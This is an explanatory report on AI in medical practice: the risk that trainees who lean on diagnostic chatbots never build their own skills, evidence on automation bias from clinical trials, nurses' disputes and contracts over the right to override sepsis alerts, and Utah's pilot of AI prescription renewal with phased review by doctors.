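Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argued in the *Guardian* in August 2026 that never-skilling is a greater danger than losing skills already learned. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese report on their article, they think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn how, but one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, miss some, and learn from what they missed, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can get a nearly complete list at once from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that about two-thirds of American doctors use. Bajaj and Sakran say that earlier technology extended what doctors could see, while AI intervenes in the thinking that training is supposed to develop.

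This argument assumes that students learn by struggling, which research on learning only partly supports. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance helps learners who have no mental pattern for a problem but can hinder those who already have one. A student who has never seen a rare disease may learn more from a well-explained answer than from guessing. If the effect holds for diagnosis, a chatbot should explain a lot to first-year students and progressively less to residents. An ordinary chatbot gives both groups the full answer whenever they ask.

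The argument also assumes that trainees turn to the chatbot before they think. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, a survey of 2,850 residents in Japan, gives some reason to doubt this. Among those who used generative AI, 13% relied on it as their main resource for differential diagnoses, while 54% relied mainly on printed or electronic textbooks. American residents may use AI more extensively. Garvey (2025) reports in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, an American Medical Association news article, that most do far more with the tools than look up quick answers.

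Two experiments outside medicine support the idea that help can displace learning. One is the Anthropic trial in which software engineers who had used an AI assistant did worse on a quiz afterwards. Lenharo adds that both groups could search the web and read instructions for the task, so the trial compared AI with ordinary help. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code. That is worrying for medicine, because AI leaves doctors the job of finding errors.

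The other is an April 2026 paper by Liu, Christian and colleagues, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites. They found that AI assistance makes people less persistent and hurts their performance when they work independently. Less persistence could matter a good deal in diagnosis, since a resident who gives up early on a puzzling patient misses the most useful practice. But an experiment differs greatly from a residency, which lasts three years or more and includes supervisors, exams and patients who come back.

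### Chatbots in diagnosis trials since 2024

Trials of chatbots in diagnosis have mostly tested whether they help doctors give better answers, not whether doctors learn. The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians, 24 of them residents, to work through written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Graders marked the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps.

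The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which after adjustment was 16 percentage points better than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had a tool that scored higher than they did and made little use of it, like the radiologists who gave too little weight to AI predictions on chest X-rays.

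*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several later trials that found larger gains. In a second trial by Goh's group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues had the AI give its opinion either before or after the physician gave theirs, and physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. A pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians do better on average with LLM help on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the gain varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

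The models have kept improving. Tanner reports that in a Harvard-led study from 2026, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, matched or outperformed trained physicians on emergency triage scenarios, the choice of tests and the management of cases. This strengthens the obsolescence account, because a school could reasonably ask why it should spend years teaching students to diagnose if software does it better than doctors.

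One reply is that written cases leave out part of the job, because someone has already questioned the patient, chosen which findings to include and put them in order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI in conditions closer to practice. The AI listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions, and the investigators still found signs of over-reliance. The other reply is that someone has to notice when the software is wrong, and several experiments have tested how well doctors do that.

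### When the chatbot is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

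| Result over all six cases | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the whole 14.4-point raw gap in first-choice diagnoses comes from the other three cases. The gap on those three would be about 29 points, and the second group would have diagnosed about 62% of them correctly. These physicians probably overcame the bad advice most of the time, but they still made many mistakes that the physicians with good advice did not.

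The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. It also had no group without the course, so the 20 hours may have helped somewhat, but they were clearly not enough. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a similar result for students, who identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after training.

*El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico*, published in September 2026 by Redacción Médica, a Spanish news outlet for health professionals, reported on a study of automation bias in residents. According to its headline, the bias reduces their diagnostic ability. The article links this to handing complex tasks to generative AI, which leaves doctors exposed when the models fail. The headline also uses the term "deskilling", a stronger claim than a finding of automation bias supports.

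*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, found that early-stage residents were the easiest to mislead. More advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 residents took part, and they read text descriptions of scans, not the images.

Students may be even more vulnerable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one while they answered exam questions. According to EndoAI (2026), each group had 37 students, who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital placements, and they answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The misleading explanations often started from accurate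 premises but reached a wrong conclusion.

Students got 21% of questions right without an explanation and 23% with a correct one, not a significant improvement. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy. Questions of this type usually have about five options, so 21% is roughly what guessing would give. The students seem to have known too little to use good advice or recognise bad advice. Those given misleading explanations were also no more confident when right than when wrong. This is some evidence against the hope that beginners will learn from well-explained answers, although reading an explanation during an exam question is not the same as studying it.

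A student who believes a plausible but wrong explanation from AI may remember it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this mis-skilling, which means learning a distorted skill from faulty output. It can happen to clinicians at any stage, and a test taken without AI would reveal it only if the test covered what they had learned wrongly.

### Evidence that AI support can teach

The usual counterexample is a study in which radiology residents scored chest X-rays better with AI help, but the researchers tested them only with the AI on.

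The Stanford ultrasound trial is better evidence of learning, because residents who had practised with guidance were faster on another company's machine that apparently had no guidance. It is unclear how far this result applies to diagnosis. Someone moving a probe sees within a second whether the picture has improved, but a diagnosis may take days to confirm, and the trainee may have moved to another ward by then. Ultrasound guidance also leaves the user to move the probe, whereas a chatbot can supply the whole answer.

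### Experienced doctors who welcome AI

Many experienced doctors say that AI improves their work, and some worry about their trainees for the same reason. Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches students and residents, wrote in an opinion article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), that AI is now a regular part of the job. Bedard feels sure of having mastered what doctors do, but less sure of keeping up with a growing body of facts. AI supplies those facts, and Bedard already has the judgement to use them.

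*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly explains that an experienced surgeon can treat AI as a second opinion and test it against years of practice, while a trainee may use the AI's answer as the framework for their own reasoning.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice noticeably more. Physicians in the Pakistani trial were less resistant to wrong advice than those in the Columbia article, and a difference in experience might explain this. The article attributes its physicians' resistance to time in practice, while the Pakistani trial required only a medical degree, registration and the AI course.

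Experience is not complete protection, however. Even the most senior radiologists in the mammography experiment misclassified more than half of the cases in which the suggested category was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician's expertise is also uneven. A cardiologist with 30 years' practice may have only a weak illness script for a rare skin disease, and so be in much the same position as a resident.

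Bedard's statement is also a self-assessment, like the doctors' answers in the American Medical Association's survey, and not a test with the AI off.

### Ways of teaching with AI

Teachers and researchers have suggested several ways to let trainees use AI without losing the practice. Few have gone through a proper test.

| Design | How far testing has gone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the AI | Tried with students and with practising physicians | Whether trainees later do better without AI |
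| AI that asks questions | Mostly proposals in medicine, with trials elsewhere | Whether it works for diagnosis |
| Periods without AI | Proposed for trainees | How much unaided practice is enough |
| Examinations without AI | Long established, but not designed to detect the effects of AI | Whether they test the step that AI removes |

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried the answer-first design with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. After consulting the chatbot, 65 students were more accurate, 26 were less accurate and 94 were unchanged. The weakest students gained the most.

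Every student committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, a step the chatbot would otherwise have removed. But no group reconsidered the case without AI, and some students would probably have improved just by looking again. The weakest students had the most room to improve and the most to gain from chance alone. Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose answers stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently didn't recognise whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues recommend that a teacher go over the case with the students afterwards.

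Whether residents form their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's may matter less for the immediate answer than for learning. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would therefore have little reason to require residents to answer first. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning residents to one order or the other for several months and then testing them all without AI.

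AI could also question trainees instead of giving them answers. The opinion article *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) suggests systems that prompt learners to explain their reasoning, interpret the context and reflect on the decision. Evidence that teaching software can work comes from outside medicine. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which an AI tutor, built on research about teaching, outperformed active learning in class. It also cites *Designing against deskilling*, which found that feedback on people's own thinking reduced how much they handed over to an LLM. However, a trainee on a busy ward can close the tutor and open an ordinary chatbot that gives the answer straight away.

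Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to work through some cases regularly without AI. They compare this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also recommend practice sessions without digital aids, in which trainees accept some inefficiency. Fares Alahdab, in an interview reposted as Awesome Capital's *ai overuse undermines young doctors* (2026), suggests that students study and test themselves without AI at regular intervals, and otherwise attempt each task before asking the AI. These are proposals, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough, although trainees might respond differently because they are acquiring a skill and not just maintaining one.

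### What an unassisted examination can detect

An examination without AI is the easiest way to find never-skilling, because ordinary work with AI can hide it almost completely. Suppose one group of residents learned to reason well and another did not. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and both groups accept its answers in those cases, their performance will differ only when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

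| Share of cases diagnosed correctly | Learned to reason | Never learned |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 90% | 90% |
| AI is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| AI is right in 95% of cases, all cases together | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| AI is off | 80% | 50% |

In daily practice the two groups differ by 2 percentage points, and a hospital would need about 4,300 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the AI off, they differ by 30 points, and about 40 cases from each group would be enough. As the software improves, the difference in daily practice shrinks, and a hospital could go longer before noticing that its new doctors cannot work without it.

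Medical students already take the US licensing exam without AI, but much of it is multiple choice. Those questions test whether students can choose from a list of answers, but the step a chatbot removes is writing the list. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want assessments to balance recognising information with generating it, and to pay more attention to how a trainee reached an answer. Oral examinations do both, and Alahdab counts poor performance in an oral examination without AI as a sign of dependence. Oral examinations also take up examiners' time, which is presumably one reason schools use so many multiple-choice tests.

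### What schools and hospitals had put in place by late 2026

Training programmes had mostly accepted AI by late 2026 but had not agreed on how to teach with it. Garvey reported in December 2025 that AI had become so common that programmes were no longer debating whether residents should use it, and now had to decide how to teach AI literacy. Ten months later, *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) described a survey of internal medicine residency directors, which found that formal teaching about AI was still inconsistent across programmes, while residents were already using generative AI informally. In the Japanese survey, 12% of residents had received training in using it as a search engine.

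*AI as Teammate* (2026) cites work by Knopf and colleagues on the lack of standardised guidelines in American medical schools. Without a common standard, how much a student practises unaided diagnosis depends on the school and often on the individual teacher. An accreditor could change that by requiring every programme to assess some diagnoses with the AI off, without deciding which tools students may use the rest of the time.

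Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

Others want schools to change the curriculum. At the November 2026 annual meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges, two educators and an AI expert urged school leaders to move quickly and to focus on the skills that only human doctors have, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026). If schools decide that diagnosis is no longer one of those skills, students could get less practice diagnosing without AI. The proposal may be sensible in the long run, but a school that dropped diagnosis now would be relying on its graduates to catch AI errors in a skill it had stopped teaching.

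Teachers have to apply any rule on trainees' use of AI, but El Tarhouny and Farghaly note that trainees often know more about the technology than the staff who supervise them. An attending who rarely uses a chatbot may not recognise a differential diagnosis that came from one.

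## Hospital nurses and automated warnings

On many hospital wards, software scores every patient's record around the clock and warns a nurse when someone may be getting worse. Nurses learned to assess such patients before the software arrived, and the dispute over these warnings is mostly about control, meaning who decides whether a warning is right and how many nurses are on duty to answer it. Penda's alerts in Kenya left the decision to the clinical officer, but a hospital warning often comes with a protocol, a list of steps the nurse must take within a set time.

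### From the record to the alarm

Hospitals use these systems most widely for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, an April 2026 study, reports that mortality rises 4% for each hour treatment is delayed.

One of the most common warning systems comes from Epic, which makes electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes, its model gives the patient a new score from 0 to 100, based on age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and the assessments that nurses enter in the chart. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert.

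After an alert, staff follow a protocol. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where the alert interrupted the nurse's work on screen and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about the patient. Other systems prescribe more of the response. Perrone (2025), of the Associated Press, reported that hundreds of hospitals use programs that flag emergencies and trigger step-by-step plans for care. For sepsis, such a plan would usually include blood cultures, a lactate test and early antibiotics.

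### An alert that the nurse thinks is wrong

In Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026), James Walker, a nurse at the northern Michigan hospital, described how a bad reading could cause the software to make an error. For example, a blood pressure cuff might sit badly on the patient, and the number might go into the record without anyone checking it.

Suppose a falsely low blood pressure reading pushes a patient's sepsis score over the threshold. The protocol gives the nurse 15 minutes to draw blood and call the team. The nurse refits the cuff, gets a normal reading, finds the patient comfortable and concludes that the alert is wrong.

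Whether the nurse can act on that conclusion depends on the hospital. MeriTalk reported that Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override decision software without a superior's permission. In a survey that Healthcare Brew describes, 29% of nurses said they couldn't override the AI with their own judgement. If the hospital requires permission, the nurse has to find a supervisor before the 15 minutes run out, and may draw the blood anyway because it is quicker. If the hospital allows overrides, the nurse would record the reason and tell the doctor, who may have seen the same alert.

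The nurse can make two kinds of mistake, and the rules treat them differently.

| Rules | The nurse follows a wrong alert | The nurse overrides a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | The hospital or software company can argue that the nurse should have noticed | The nurse has broken the protocol, and the record shows it |
| New York contracts of 2026 | The reported clauses do not mention liability | The contract backs the nurse's right to use clinical judgement |
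| California bill AB 2575 | The employer may not punish the nurse solely for relying on the alert, and the hospital or company may not use the failure to override as a defence | The employer may not punish the nurse solely for overriding, but a patient might still sue |

Without special protection, a nurse risks blame both for following an automated warning and for overriding it. Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues warn in *Regulating at the AI frontier* that nurses may have to answer for AI outputs that they did not design, do not fully understand or have no authority to override. Following the protocol is usually safer for the nurse, even when it is worse for the patient, because nurses have to explain only their departures from it.

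### How often the alarm is right

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a patient who will develop sepsis higher than one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

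Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had sepsis. The Michigan team also excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. That matters because the first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help.

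Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the original formula, which used the same fixed weights at every hospital, with a large set of decision trees that each hospital can train on data from its own past patients. Epic also switched to a clinical definition of sepsis, based on signs of infection and organ failure.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table converts their results into approximate numbers of patients, at a threshold where the new model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

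| Health system | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases per 1,000 visits | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

Even at MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients best, about four in five flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Sepsis is rare there, so a small error rate among the many patients without it causes more alarms than the few real cases do.

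The table counts each visit once, but the software rescores patients every 15 minutes and can raise the alarm again. If every alert is counted, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially but leaves the remaining alerts just as likely to be wrong.

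The new model may do slightly worse in practice than these figures suggest. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also counted sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. Wong and colleagues think this did little to inflate the results, since the sepsis rate did not change when the new model arrived.

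Many nurses still work with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside evaluations of Epic's tools published up to that month and found an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports. Individual evaluations of the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Whether nurses are right to distrust the alerts may therefore depend on their hospital, and they can't tell without a local test.

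### Whether the warnings help patients

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. In Wong and colleagues' data, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, and about one sepsis patient in ten died in hospital. Suppose each alert takes a nurse ten minutes and each correct one brings treatment forward by three hours. If a three-hour delay raises the risk of death from 10% to 11.25%, a hospital prevents one death for every 80 cases it treats earlier. At 35 alerts per case, preventing one death takes 80 × 35 × 10 minutes, or about 470 hours, of nursing.

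Many hospitals would accept that trade-off. But the calculation assumes that every correct alert speeds up treatment and that delay itself causes the extra deaths, even though sicker patients may differ in other ways. It also leaves out the patients who waited while nurses answered the false alarms.

*Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system with 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department. In the intervention group, the system alerted a pharmacist as well as the treating clinicians when it flagged a patient. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial took place in 2019, so the alerts probably came from Epic's first model.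 If so, a mediocre model helped because a pharmacist was ready to act on its alerts.

The evidence on warnings sent to nurses is weaker. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied a different model at two emergency departments in San Diego. After the warnings began, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The study compared the months before and after the warnings began, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

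Clinicians with more authority than nurses reject many alerts. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors and other prescribers at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed only 38% of those. A similar count for nurses would mean little at a hospital where they need permission to override an alert, because a low override rate could reflect that rule rather than the quality of the alerts.

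### The hospitals' case

Perrone reports that hospitals say AI makes nurses more efficient and eases burnout and understaffing. Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, told Interlochen Public Radio that AI targets administrative burden and support for clinical decisions, two problems that contribute to burnout. Munson had not yet bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for its nurses. Nursing regulators make a similar argument. *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era*, by Zhong, Spector and colleagues, cites a projection of about 194,500 openings for registered nurses a year in the United States from 2023 to 2033 and presents AI as a chance to relieve the pressure.

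The trial at MetroHealth and the lead times support the claim about earlier detection fairly well. The claim about understaffing is weaker, at least for warnings. Wong and colleagues suggest that hospitals use team huddles or bedside checks by nurses to separate true alarms from false ones, but those checks take up nurses' time, which an understaffed ward lacks.

### The unions' case

Nurses' unions argue that software moves judgement from bedside nurses to managers. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United told the Senate that hospitals had used such systems "in attempts to outsource, devalue, deskill, and automate our work". This is deskilling in Braverman's sense, a change employers make to a job. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), writes that AI tools at some hospitals already track how long a nurse takes to dispense a drug. Kane adds that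 health-record companies are marketing AI that checks charts before the end of a shift, which would call nurses' clinical judgement into question.

Some of Kane's argument is prediction, such as the claim that these recordings serve to teach machines to do nurses' jobs. The complaint about who chooses the tools has support outside the unions. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University who studies AI in hospitals, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers often buy the technology and hand it down to nurses who did not help design it.

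Staffing software affects nurses' working conditions more than any single alert. It estimates how much care each patient needs and converts the total into a number of nurses. Suppose a ward has 24 patients and the software allows 2.5 hours of nursing for each over a 12-hour shift. That makes 60 hours, or five nurses. If the nurses judge that each patient needs 3 hours, the ward needs 72 hours, or six nurses. By their estimate the ward is one nurse short, and the five on shift have to answer all the alerts.

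National Nurses United's survey suggests that disagreements over staffing estimates are common, but it doesn't show whether the nurses' or the software's estimates were closer to what patients needed. A nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert can examine the patient and object, but the staffing estimate has usually determined the number of nurses before the shift begins, so a right to override alerts doesn't address understaffing.

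Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that newer clinicians are already losing skills where AI helps with triage. Fergus gives no figures.

### What nurses have won in contracts

Nurses in New York have won some of the clearest contract terms on AI. In 2025, nurses at South Shore University Hospital on Long Island gained the right to review AI tools before the hospital introduces them. Kane calls this a first for a nurses' contract in the state. On 12 January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York City hospital systems went on strike, with AI among their concerns. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts in February, and those at NewYork-Presbyterian did so after 41 days on strike.

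Gothamist reviewed three of these contracts. In each, nurses may use their clinical judgement to override an AI recommendation and may raise concerns about the technology without repercussions. If AI shrinks the workforce, management must meet with the union.

The job clause is much weaker than the override clause. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) quotes the hospital's contract, which says that if AI "directly causes" a fall in staff numbers, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber writes for the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, but Schreiber is right that the wording guarantees only a discussion.

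When Montefiore's nurses returned from the strike, 12 who worked in utilisation review, making the case to insurers for covering patients' care, had to use software from Datavant. They lost their jobs in July. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official at the hospital calls this a violation of the new contract. Montefiore denies that it replaced workers with Datavant. It told Truthdig that the product is a nonclinical program for paperwork, but did not address whether it uses AI.

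The dispute shows that a hospital can avoid the "directly causes" clause by arguing that a program isn't AI or that it cut the jobs for another reason. The two sides also disagree about what the nurses did. If the work was paperwork, automating it could have freed them for care that needs a nursing licence, as the hopeful account predicts, but Montefiore eliminated the positions. If it was clinical judgement, as the nurses say, the hospital has moved part of nursing to software. Twelve jobs are a small sample, but both outcomes fit McKinlay and Stoeckle's account.

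Other agreements give nurses a say earlier or leave more to negotiation.

| Hospital | Terms on AI |
|---|---|
| Mission Hospital, North Carolina (2024) | No use without the union's approval, according to National Nurses United |
| South Shore, New York (2025) | Nurses review tools before the hospital introduces them |
| Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) | Nurses may override AI and raise concerns, and management must discuss job losses |
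| Munson, Michigan (tentative, June 2026) | "Guardrails" whose details the union held back until its members had voted |

Mission's clause gives nurses the most power because it applies before a tool reaches the ward, when the tool is still easy to change, whereas an override clause helps one nurse with one patient. The University of Miami Business Law Review's *From the Picket Line to the Bottom Line* describes the New York clauses as a move beyond pay and benefits into operational control, the kind of authority that Freidson placed among the terms of work.

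The more useful parts of the New York contracts for staffing don't mention AI. They set standards that an arbitrator can enforce, whatever the software recommends. Enforcement is slow, however. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded nurses about $400,000 for violations at NewYork-Presbyterian in early 2026, and that the hospital appealed and had not paid.

### Which bills became law

Most nurses have no such contract, so unions have also asked legislators for a right to override. Galatzan and colleagues reviewed state legislation up to 31 March 2025 and found bills to protect nurses' scope of practice or autonomy in Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon, California and Maine. None had become law. Minnesota's bill would have barred hospitals from using technology that limits a nurse's "full exercise of independent professional judgment". Oregon enacted a law later that year, but it only reserves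 nursing titles for humans.

California's AB 2575 has gone further than those bills. National Nurses United backed it, and the legislature passed it in 2026, though the governor can veto bills the legislature passes. According to the Legislature's analysis, anyone providing direct patient care may override decision software if they judge, within their scope of practice, that doing so is necessary for the patient. Workers who suffer retaliation may complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. An earlier version also barred employers from using technology to replace workers' professional judgement in patient care, but that ban seems to have been dropped.

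The protection against retaliation covers punishment "based solely" on an override or on reliance. A hospital that disciplines a nurse for overriding an alert and for finishing late could argue that the override was only one reason. The liability rule probably protects nurses more, because it removes a software company's or hospital's incentive to blame a nurse for missing its error.

Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would require hospitals and other covered organisations to let professionals override AI in a timely manner, and to ensure that AI output does not replace their independent judgement. An Illinois bill instead defines clinical decision support as information that assists a nurse's judgement and allows independent review of its basis. A sepsis score given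 without reasons might not meet that definition.

The state laws that passed in 2026 mostly concern insurers. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists an Indiana law that stops health insurers from reducing a claim using AI alone, without a professional's review of the medical record. A Utah law, in force from January 2027, requires health professionals who refuse coverage to rely on their own medical judgement rather than an AI recommendation. Both laws protect a clinician's independent judgement about paying for care, but neither would help a nurse who has 15 minutes to answer a sepsis alert.

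## AI that renews prescriptions in Utah, and proposals to license AI

Hospital warning systems advise or press licensed nurses, but in Utah software is taking over a decision that normally requires a licence. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew a prescription by answering questions from an AI built by Doctronic, a health technology company. Seven months after launch, a doctor still approved every renewal, but the plan is for the software to issue most of them by itself.

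### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend rules for a trial period. The office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a contract signed in October 2025, commits the division not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions. Federal law doesn't let AI handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

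The software therefore has no licence. The division has agreed not to act against it for one task for 12 months, and either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time. Without the one extension the contract allows, the term would have run out in late October 2026.

Under the contract, the division also will not discipline a clinician who works for Doctronic, relies on the AI and never deals with the patient, if the clinician's only role is to be the named prescriber. This is close to the opposite of working at the top of the licence, because the clinician leaves the judgement to the software.

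### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

The AI then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. It must pass the case on when the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient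 may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah programme covers 191 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list in the contract includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

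Doctors' oversight decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

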